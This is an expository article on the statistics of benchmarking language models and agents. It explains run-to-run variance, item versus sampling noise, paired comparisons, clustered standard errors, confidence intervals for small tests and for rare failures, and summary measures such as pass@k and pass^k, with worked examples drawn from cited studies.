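The number of items and the model's chance of getting each one right explain most of these differences. If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right, the variance of its mark on that item is *p*(1 − *p*). This variance peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. If the model's successes on different items are independent, the standard deviation of the whole score is the square root of the sum of these variances, divided by the number of items.

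Scores vary much less between runs when a benchmark has more items. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, the standard deviation of its score is 9.1 points for 30 items and 2.2 points for 500. Abdin and colleagues report that their model Phi-4-reasoning had a standard deviation of 6.3 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 0.5 points on Omni-MATH, which has more than 4,000 problems. The ratio between these is about 13, close to the 12 or so that the formula predicts if the problems are equally uncertain.

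How much a score varies between runs also depends on the difficulty of the items, which the average score indicates only roughly. A model with a 50% chance on every item and a model that always gets the same half right both average 50%, but the second model's score never varies. A model that scores 95% can't have many items that it gets right only about half the time, and Abdin and colleagues found narrower ranges for the models with the highest and lowest averages. The same principle applies to the copyright requests in Larsen's study, which the models complied with about half the time, leaving more room for variation.

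Multiple-choice tests have a reputation for stability, which goes back to an early study of sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, ran seven models many times at temperature 1.0. On four of their tests, the results were:

| Test | Items | Runs per model | Standard deviation (points) | Largest gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
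| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 128 | 2.5 to 4.9 | 27.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 128 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 3,000 | 32 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.8 |
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | 4,000 | 16 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.5 |

Song and colleagues attribute the stability of the last two tests to their limited range of possible answers, but these tests are also much longer. If MMLU-Redux had only 164 questions of the same kind, its standard deviations would rise to between 1.5 and 3.0 points, which is most of the way to HumanEval's. The last column exaggerates the contrast further, because the gap between the best and worst runs tends to be wider among 128 runs than among 16. A limited range of answers probably helps somewhat, but a short multiple-choice test can still be noisy. GPT-4o changed half of its answers over ten runs on Atil and colleagues' 100 multiple-choice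 questions in college mathematics.

The arithmetic assumes that luck on one item is independent of luck on the next. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It tested 12 models, and separately ten prompting strategies on a single small model, on six kinds of task, with 30 runs of each combination. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the marks on individual items. About a quarter of the variance was left after allowing for the task, the system, the item and the number of tokens used. Independent luck on single items would show up in that remainder.

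Sometimes, though, whole runs seem to shift. In the 2024 study, Llama 3 8B averaged 64.4% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. At that average, independent answers to 1,319 questions would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. Something must have moved many answers in the same direction in some of the runs. The same may be true of the 27.5-point gap on HumanEval, so that gap shouldn't be taken as a measure of sampling noise alone.

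Evidence on whether long outputs and many agent steps increase variation is more mixed. Atil and colleagues found longer answers less stable, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because an early difference affects every later step. But two runs that diverge can still both succeed or both fail, and a task can't add more variance than a coin toss. With 500 tasks and the average scores in the agent study, independent random variation on each task could produce standard deviations of at most 1.7 to 2.2 points. The observed standard deviations were 42% to 97% of the maximum for their configuration. The same calculation for MMLU-Redux gives 49% to 77%. These coding agents were therefore only slightly noisier per item than chatbots answering multiple-choice questions at temperature 1.0.

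Potatmitis and colleagues tested output length more directly by raising the reasoning effort of three models, which makes them write more before answering. Token counts rose steadily, but the spread between runs didn't clearly change. They made only ten runs at each setting, too few to detect a moderate increase. Lowering the temperature to zero didn't narrow the spread in this study either.

Replacing the model's scores with exact ones did narrow the spread between runs. Some of the strategies search through many partial solutions and ask the model to score each one. On Game of 24, a number puzzle, the researchers had a program score them exactly instead, which also raised the average result. This suggests that agent steps add the most noise where the system makes an uncertain judgement and then acts on it.

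### When the order changes

Two systems with overlapping score ranges can change places between runs. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview's ten runs at its recommended temperature ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, and Devstral-2's ranged from 32.2% to 37.0%. If the scores follow a bell curve, as nearly all of those in the study roughly did, a single run of each would put DeepSWE-preview ahead about 40% of the time. But the averages, 34.4% and 34.9%, are too close for ten runs to establish which agent is better on these tasks, so neither order can be called a reversal of the correct one. On the simpler scaffold, Devstral-2's worst run (61.8%) scored nearly twice as high as DeepSWE-preview's best (32.4%), so one run of each is enough to rank them.

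The 20-seed runs of small reasoning models, the 50 runs of AIME 2025 and the refusal tests all show that results vary between runs. In the first two, the variation is larger than many published leads. Like most studies of spread, none of them measures how often a worse system ranks above a better one.

*ReasonBENCH* does provide such a count. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one document, Potatmitis and colleagues compared the 30 runs of the best prompting strategy with those of its nearest competitor. The best strategy won 77% of the comparisons. The best model won 88% against its nearest competitor. An evaluator who ran each strategy once would therefore miss the better one in nearly a quarter of cases, either because the weaker one won or because they tied. If scores follow a bell curve, a 77% win rate means the true gap is about one standard deviation of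 a single run's score. Both figures compare neighbours in the ranking on one task, and systems further apart rarely change places. Averaged over all six tasks and 30 runs, the top model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.76 and the second 0.65, with narrow margins of error.

The clearest change of order comes from programming contests. Codeforces, a website that holds them, gives each human participant an Elo rating, a number used to predict who will beat whom. Developers often publish such ratings for their models. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five models three times each on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had an average rating of 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third. The first and third runs differ by 349 points, and under the Elo formula a player with that lead should win 88% of the time.

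In the first run, MiniMax-M2 was 467 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.1. By the third, DeepSeek's rating had risen from 1,365 to 1,580, and MiniMax-M2 was 97 points behind. MiniMax-M2 still has the higher average, but three runs are too few to show which model is better when ratings vary this much. Kimi K2's rating stayed between 1,919 and 1,948, ahead of both models in every run.

The rating method makes these swings larger. The researchers rank the model among a contest's human entrants by problems solved and failed attempts, then find the rating that would predict this rank. Contests in their collection average about seven problems, so solving one more or one fewer can shift the model's rank by hundreds of places. In one contest in the hardest division, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest differed by 1,348 points. Averaging over eight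 contests dampens such jumps, but the test is still short. A plain count of problems solved would probably have moved much less.

On longer tests, rankings can be very steady even when individual results are not. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran the same judge model ten times on Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval (805 prompts), two tests in which the judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline. Many individual verdicts changed, but each of the ten models stayed on the same side of the baseline in every run. The leader and the members of the top three and top five also stayed the same. Only one pair in the middle of the table swapped places, in four of the ten runs. With some other judges, the top three or top five changed, but the leader never did. These runs repeated only the judging, and fresh answers from the models would add more variation.

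Other reversals in this literature come from changing a setting, and repeating the runs doesn't remove them. On Arena-Hard, Song and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B scored 23.7% and Llama 3 8B scored 23.5% under greedy decoding. With sampling, averaged over 16 runs, Llama led 18.4% to 16.1%. Qwen's greedy lead is tiny, so this is weak evidence of a true reversal. There is stronger evidence from the coding agents on R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was developed from, 34.4% to 23.9% at the recommended temperatures but lost 19.2% to 22.3% at temperature zero. Each R2E-Gym figure is an average of ten runs, and the gap at temperature zero is about four times its standard error.

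On the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview stayed ahead at both settings, so the reversal depends on the scaffold as well as the temperature. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that average mathematics scores could move by up to 15 points as the temperature varied between 0 and 1. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed across tests. This compares the models as their users would want to run them, but it favors whichever developer searches hardest for a good setting, unless the evaluator chooses the temperatures using questions that are not part of the ranking.

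## How many runs and items does a fair comparison need?

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can test a model on more items or run it more times on the same items. Extra items reduce both item noise and sampling noise, while extra runs reduce only sampling noise. The better choice depends on the size of each kind of noise, the cost of a new item, and whether the evaluator wants one model's score or the difference between two models' scores.

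### The variance of an average score

Suppose a test has N items and the model attempts each one R times, with every attempt earning a mark of 0 or 1. If its probability of success on an item is *p*, a single mark has variance *p*(1 − *p*), as before, and the average of R independent attempts has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/R. But *p* also differs from item to item, so drawing the items at random from a large stock adds variance of its own. Call the variance of *p* across items the item variance, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items the sampling variance. The score is an average over N independently drawn items, so the sum of the two parts shrinks by a factor of N:

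variance of the score = (item variance + sampling variance / R) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this decomposition to language model testing from general statistics, where it follows from the law of total variance.

When answers are scored 0 or 1, the item variance and sampling variance always add up to the average score times one minus the average score, which is 0.21 for a model that averages 70%. If the item variance is 0.16 and the sampling variance is 0.05, one run of a 100-item test gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Five runs lower it to 4.1, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.0. Using the same 500 attempts on 500 different items would lower it to 2.0.

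An evaluator needs at least two runs per item to separate sampling variance from item variance. To estimate the sampling variance, the evaluator computes *s*(1 − *s*) for each item, where *s* is the share of its R runs that succeeded, multiplies it by R/(R − 1) to correct for the small number of runs, and averages the results over all items. Subtracting 1/R of the sampling variance from the variance of the items' average scores then gives an estimate of the item variance. When Wang compared two models on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimated item variance of their difference was off by about 70% without this subtraction, and adding questions didn't help.

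Many papers instead report the standard deviation of the overall scores from the R runs, which measures only sampling noise and estimates it imprecisely. In Wang's example, a model answers 100 questions in each of five runs, with an even chance of success on each question. The standard deviation computed from the five overall scores is typically off by about a third, while an estimate computed question by question from the same data is within about 2%.

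### These questions, or questions like them?

The standard error for five runs of 100 items depends on which questions the claim covers. For the model above, it is 4.1 points if the claim extends to other questions of the same kind, because repeated attempts at one question reveal little about performance on others. If the claim covers only these 100 questions, item variance drops out of the formula and the standard error is 1.0 point. Treating the 500 attempts as independent answers gives 2.0 points, which is about half the correct figure in the first case and twice the correct figure in the second.

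Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found almost exactly these factors in real data. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. They used LeetCode's own tests to check whether each of the 15,840 programs was correct. They computed 95% intervals, which are ranges built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct interval was 18.2 points wide for a claim about problems like these and 4.1 points wide for a claim about these 99 problems only. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for the broader claim and about twice as wide as it should have been for the narrower one.

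In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled interval contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals from versions of a method called the bootstrap contained it 93.5% to 95.6% of the time. The bootstrap draws 99 problems at random from the 99, allowing repeats and keeping each problem's five results together, and recomputes the score. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the recomputed scores as the interval.

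It is often unclear which claim a published interval supports. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for agents working in a command line, for intervals that cover only the random variation in model outputs. Such intervals are right for those tasks but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general. Almost nobody draws benchmark items at random from a defined population, which also weakens the broader claim in a way that statistics can't fix. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent public problems and say that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation.

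### One score, or the difference between two?

More runs reduce only the sampling variance, so even unlimited runs would divide the variance of a single-run score by at most 1 + (sampling variance / item variance). Zhou and colleagues call this limit the variance ceiling. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Repetition could therefore narrow the typical model's interval by at most 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, which left little variation for averaging to reduce.

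Wang reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that averaging repeated answers can greatly sharpen a comparison. His example is HumanEval, the test of 164 short programs, with two typical models that each solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
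| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

A gap is significant here if two equally good models would show one this large less than 5% of the time. An unpaired comparison uses only the two overall scores, while a paired comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores on each item.

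Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference barely moves. Write *a* for the first model's probability of success on an item and *b* for the second's. The item variance of the difference is the variance of *a* − *b*, which equals the two models' item variances added together, minus twice their covariance (a measure of how far they rise and fall together). Sampling noise doesn't cancel in this way, because each model's luck on a question is independent of the other's. The two sampling variances simply add up, so the formula becomes:

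variance of the difference = (variance of *a* − *b* + combined sampling variance / R) / N

Suppose a developer compares the model from the earlier example with a new version that has the same variances. The two find nearly the same questions hard, so the item variance of the difference is only 0.02. The combined sampling variance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. On 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

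| Quantity | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Difference, unpaired | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Difference, paired | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to the top row, and Wang's advice to the bottom row. Pairing removes most of the item noise, so most of what remains is sampling noise, which more runs can reduce. In this example, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 13% for one score and by 59% for the paired difference.

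The benefit of extra runs depends on how alike the models are. The example implies a correlation of about 0.94 between the two models' chances of answering each item correctly, which is plausible for two versions of one model but high for unrelated models. At a correlation of 0.5, five runs would only lower the paired standard error from 5.1 points to 4.2. Wang measured real pairs on many tests and found that sampling noise usually exceeded item noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half that from sampling.

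The ratio was about one to six when he used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training methods that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between the methods. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. It rose to 3.5 standard errors when he averaged the answers from five successive stages of training as a substitute for repeated runs.

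Pairing and repetition don't guarantee a clear ranking, though. Zhou and colleagues used both to compare adjacent models in their table of 16, and still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level. Many of the gaps were tiny. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% and GPT-4.1-mini 59.0%. The three pairs they could separate were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart. The widest gap they couldn't resolve was 5.5 points, between Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors if the claim concerns only these 99 problems, so Flash-Lite is clearly better on this set, but it might not be better on a different one.

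The standard error of a paired difference depends on which two models are compared, so no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison. Readers who have only a published table can use Wang's approximation that, with one run per model, this standard error is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. If two agents each solve about 70% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.0 points, so a lead of less than four points could easily be luck.

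Averaging enough runs also makes trivial differences statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough runs will show that the second is better, though few users would notice the difference. An evaluator should decide separately how large a difference matters.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 where the services allowed it, and they warn that their ceilings apply only to that configuration. Wang found that sampling noise tended to dominate paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. In his results on CRUXEval, which asks models to reason about what short programs do, sampling noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. The total noise of a single run was about the same at both temperatures.

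Miller uses an idealised case to show why lowering the temperature needn't reduce the total variance. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item variance is 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The sampling variance disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4, so a single run is as noisy as before and repeating it doesn't help. At the original temperature, two runs would have cut the variance of the score by a third, and four runs by half.

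Lowering the temperature can also shift the score, as greedy decoding did for Llama 3.1 8B. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. When a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, with no reasoning beforehand, he suggests recording the probability of the correct token instead of sampling an answer. This eliminates the sampling variance without changing the model's behaviour, but it is possible only if the service provides the probabilities.

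### Choosing the number of items and runs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Evaluators who work it out beforehand can avoid paying for a test that was never likely to answer their question. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal models and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula then becomes:

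items needed = 7.85 × (variance of *a* − *b* + combined sampling variance / R) / (difference to detect)²

The 7.85 comes from the bell curve, as the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.96 guards against false alarms and the 0.84 against missed differences. Halving the difference to detect quadruples the number of items. For the two versions of a model in the earlier example, detecting a gap of three points would take roughly:

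| Design | Items needed | Attempts by both models |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model, one run | 3,660 for each model | 7,300 |
| Same items, one run | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| Same items, 5 runs | 350 | 3,500 |
| Same items, 20 runs | 220 | 8,800 |

With 100 items, the smallest gap this comparison could reliably detect is 9.7 points with one run and 5.6 points with five. A developer who expects a change to improve the score by two points would learn very little from either.

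Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no sampling variance and the item variance is 1/9, so he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The 1/9 appears to be a mistake. He assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12 and about 730 questions. The same mistake affects his example of a 198-question test with noisier answers. He calculates that going from one run to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but with 1/12 it falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. His advice still holds after the correction, but no single number suits every test because the variances differ so much between pairs of models.

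If suitable new items cost nothing, one run on more items is always the best use of a fixed number of attempts. In the table, the one-run design with shared items needs the fewest. But good items are often expensive, since somebody has to write each one, check it and make sure that the models haven't seen it in training. Zhou and colleagues minimise the variance for a fixed budget that covers both items and attempts. The best number of runs is the square root of:

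(sampling variance / item variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of one run on it)

Suppose a new item costs as much as 20 attempts. In a paired comparison, each run on an item takes two attempts, one by each model, so a new item costs ten times as much as a run. With a variance ratio of 5 to 1, the best number of runs per item is the square root of 10 × 5, or about seven. For one model's score, each run takes one attempt and the variance ratio is 0.31, so the best number is only two or three.

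The number of runs doesn't have to be exactly optimal. To detect a three-point difference at these prices, using five runs per item would cost only about 3% more in total than using seven, while using one would cost more than twice as much. For a single model's score on their own test, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once an item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and that five runs are ideal when it costs between 70 and 90 times as much. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate the variances before spending the rest of the budget, preferably on new problems. Their estimates from such small pilots were rough, so a pilot can show little more than whether repetition is nearly useless or very useful.

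Large effects don't need this much care. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents an automatically generated explanation of how each bug arises, computed from the benchmark's own tests. The share of 300 software issues that the agents resolved with Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. The diagnosis led them to resolve about 11 new issues for each one they stopped resolving, so an average agent would gain about 74 issues and lose about seven.

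The sign test, a simple paired test, ignores the issues on which both versions did equally well and divides the net gain by the square root of gains plus losses. Here the result is 67 divided by 9, or more than seven standard errors. Across repeated runs, every run with the diagnosis significantly beat every run without it.

A handful of runs can also be enough when the two systems share a source of random variation. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write programs that solve the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, then tried to improve the programs by automated trial and error. Each time, they compared the results with and without this search from the same starting program. In three such pairs, the search raised the number of puzzles solved by 9.7, 12.2 and 7.8. A starting program that happens to be good raises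 both scores, so its effect largely cancels out when they are compared.

The average gain was 9.9 puzzles, with a standard error of 1.3. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the standard error, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, from about 4.5 to 15.3 puzzles. The gain is real for these 120 puzzles, though its size is uncertain. Three repeats on the same puzzles can't show how the gain would vary on others.

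### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator draws each item independently. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, one question translated into several languages, or many coding tasks from one project. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than one question about each of ten passages.

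Clustered standard errors correct for this by including the correlation between marks in the same group. Miller calculated them from real results of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it was just 10% larger. For a paired comparison, the same correction applies to the differences between the two models' marks.

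When every group has *m* items, grouping multiplies the variance by approximately 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two marks from the same group. Pooling repeated runs is the same mistake on a smaller scale, with each item as a group of R attempts. In the 100-item example, ρ is 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76. With five runs, the correct variance is therefore about four times the pooled estimate, and the correct standard error is about twice the pooled one.

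*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how much scores vary when a team uses a small subset of a benchmark to save money. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between subsets. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Part of this difference arises because 100 templates are a large share of the 250 available, so the subsets differ less. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Going from five to ten variants per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

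Coding tasks were much less alike. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and ρ was only about 0.03 for a typical agent. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one project, because a single group can't show how groups differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other results on the same benchmark and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With estimates from ten earlier agents, the widened intervals for other agents contained the true score about 94% of the time, even when all the tasks came from one project. But ρ differed between agents, so an evaluator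 should recalculate it once the new agent's results are in.

### Small tests

The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators shouldn't trust it below a few hundred items. If a model gets every question right, its estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width at all, as though ten right answers proved that the model never fails. They recommend other methods, which avoid this. For a model that gets 10 of 10 questions right and one that gets 27 of 30, the 95% intervals are:

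| Method | 10 of 10 | 27 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Score ± 1.96 standard errors | 100% to 100% | 79% to 101% |
| Wilson | 72% to 100% | 74% to 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 69% to 100% | 73% to 98% |
| Bayesian, all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 72% to 100% | 74% to 96% |

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the variance calculated from each candidate accuracy rather than from the score. Clopper–Pearson uses exact probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian method treats every accuracy as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model, and both take one or two lines of code.

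The usual interval is less reliable on smaller tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, a fairly mild error, but did much worse with ten or fewer. These simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

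Comparisons and grouped questions are harder to handle on small tests, where the ordinary bootstrap and Miller's clustered standard errors both did poorly. Bowyer and colleagues provide a free software library with Bayesian methods for both cases. The simple intervals in the table require one independent score per item, so entering 30 questions run five times each as 150 attempts would repeat the pooling mistake.

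### When nothing happens

Safety tests often look for behaviour that should almost never occur, such as an agent deleting files without permission, and it is easy to overrate a test that finds none. If the behaviour occurs with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible value of *q* is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

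If an agent makes ten attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 26%. An agent that deletes files in a quarter of its attempts would still pass such a test more than one time in 20. After 100 attempts without a failure, the limit is 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such attempts. Except in very small tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. These limits are one-sided, which suits the question of how high the failure rate could be. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives slightly higher upper limits, 31% for ten attempts and 3.6% for 100.

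Repeated attempts count separately only if they are independent for the claim being tested. An evaluator might run ten prompts ten times each and never see the behaviour. If some prompts always trigger it and others never do, the repeats add no information, and the test shows only that fewer than about 26% of such prompts trigger it. If the behaviour depends on chance in every attempt, all 100 attempts count and the upper limit on its rate is 3%. Most cases probably lie in between, and the evaluator can't tell where from these results.

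Comparing rare behaviours between two models takes still more attempts. Suppose one model misbehaves in three of 100 independent attempts and the other in none. Even if both were equally likely to misbehave, all three cases would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

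## Should repeated runs be averaged, voted on or reported by their best result?

An evaluator who runs a model ten times on each of 500 tasks must turn 5,000 results into one score. The average is the right choice for ranking models by how well they usually do. Other summaries measure different things, such as whether a model solves a task at least once or every time, and they can rank the same models differently.

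### Five summaries of the same attempts

The mean is the share of all attempts that succeed. It estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks. In majority voting, only the most common answer among the attempts at a task is graded. Best-run reporting gives only the score of the highest-scoring complete run.

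Suppose model A always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 45% chance of solving any task on any attempt. With five runs of each, their expected scores are:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (pass@1) | 50% | 45% |
| At least one success (pass@5) | 50% | 95% |
| Five successes (pass^5) | 50% | 2% |
| Majority vote of five | 50% | 41% |
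| Best of five runs | 50% | 51% |

Model B fails a task five times in a row 5% of the time (0.55⁵) and succeeds five times in a row 2% of the time (0.45⁵). The majority-vote figure assumes that B's wrong answers to a task all agree, so B needs three right answers out of five to win the vote. In the last row, B overtakes A purely by luck, because B's score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of five points.

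B is better for a programmer who can test five candidate programs and keep one that works, while A is better for a company that needs the same request handled correctly every time.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If an evaluator knew a model's chance *p* of solving a task, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k would be *p*^k. In practice, the evaluator knows only that *c* of *m* attempts succeeded. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, gave an unbiased estimator for pass@k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k with a matching one:

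pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, k) / C(*m*, k)

pass^k = C(*c*, k) / C(*m*, k)

Here C(*m*, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of *m*. Ten attempts form 45 possible pairs. If six of the ten succeed, both attempts fail in six of those pairs and both succeed in 15. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 6/45, or 0.867, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 0.333. The evaluator calculates both metrics for each task and averages each one across tasks.

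Putting the observed 60% into the formulas for a known *p* would give 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.36 for pass^2. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k. For example, a model that solves a task half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25, but the shortcut's estimates from two attempts average 0.375.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says the estimator requires independent attempts and a number of attempts, *m*, that is reasonably large relative to *k*. Ten attempts contain 252 different groups of five, but five attempts contain only one, so each task would score either 0 or 1. The paper mainly criticizes the practice of counting test cases run on one program as separate attempts.

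Applying the formulas to a model's overall score is also a mistake. In the coding-agent study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. As *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out, a model's overall pass@k curve is an average of the curves for individual tasks. Two models with the same average score can therefore have very different pass@k curves.

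Neither pass@k nor pass^k limits what one run can score, although Bjarnason and colleagues call the first an optimistic bound and the second a pessimistic one. DeepSWE-preview's worst run scored 31.6%, about twice its pass^5. Consistency evidently depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more consistent, because Devstral-2 had a narrower spread on the simpler scaffold, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. But Devstral-2 also had the study's largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points, on R2E-Gym at temperature zero.

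For k = 2, these measures give the sampling variance used to plan a test. That variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, which equals the average of *p* minus the average of *p*², or pass@1 minus pass^2. Pass@2 exceeds pass@1 by the same amount, so an evaluator who has published pass@1 and pass^2 adds no information by publishing pass@2.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on auditing tasks. For four models in the lower half of its ranking, the share of tasks on which all k attempts passed was:

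| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33% | 21% | 10% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads on single attempts, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is ahead at k = 2 and far ahead at k = 8. Gemini's figure barely falls after k = 4, which suggests that the model solves a little under a fifth of the tasks almost every time and rarely solves the others. DeepSeek's successes are spread over more tasks, few of which it solves reliably. The gaps at k = 1 are small enough that they may be due to chance. The figures at k = 8 are also rough, because eight runs contain only one group of eight.

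The choice of measure can change the size of a lead even when the order stays the same. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt and Kimi-K3 solved 57.4%, a gap of nine points. On pass^20, the scores were 47.5% and 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. On *E-Bench* (2026), another test of agents that use software tools, Kimi-K3 led GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points on pass@3 but by only 1.2 on pass^3.

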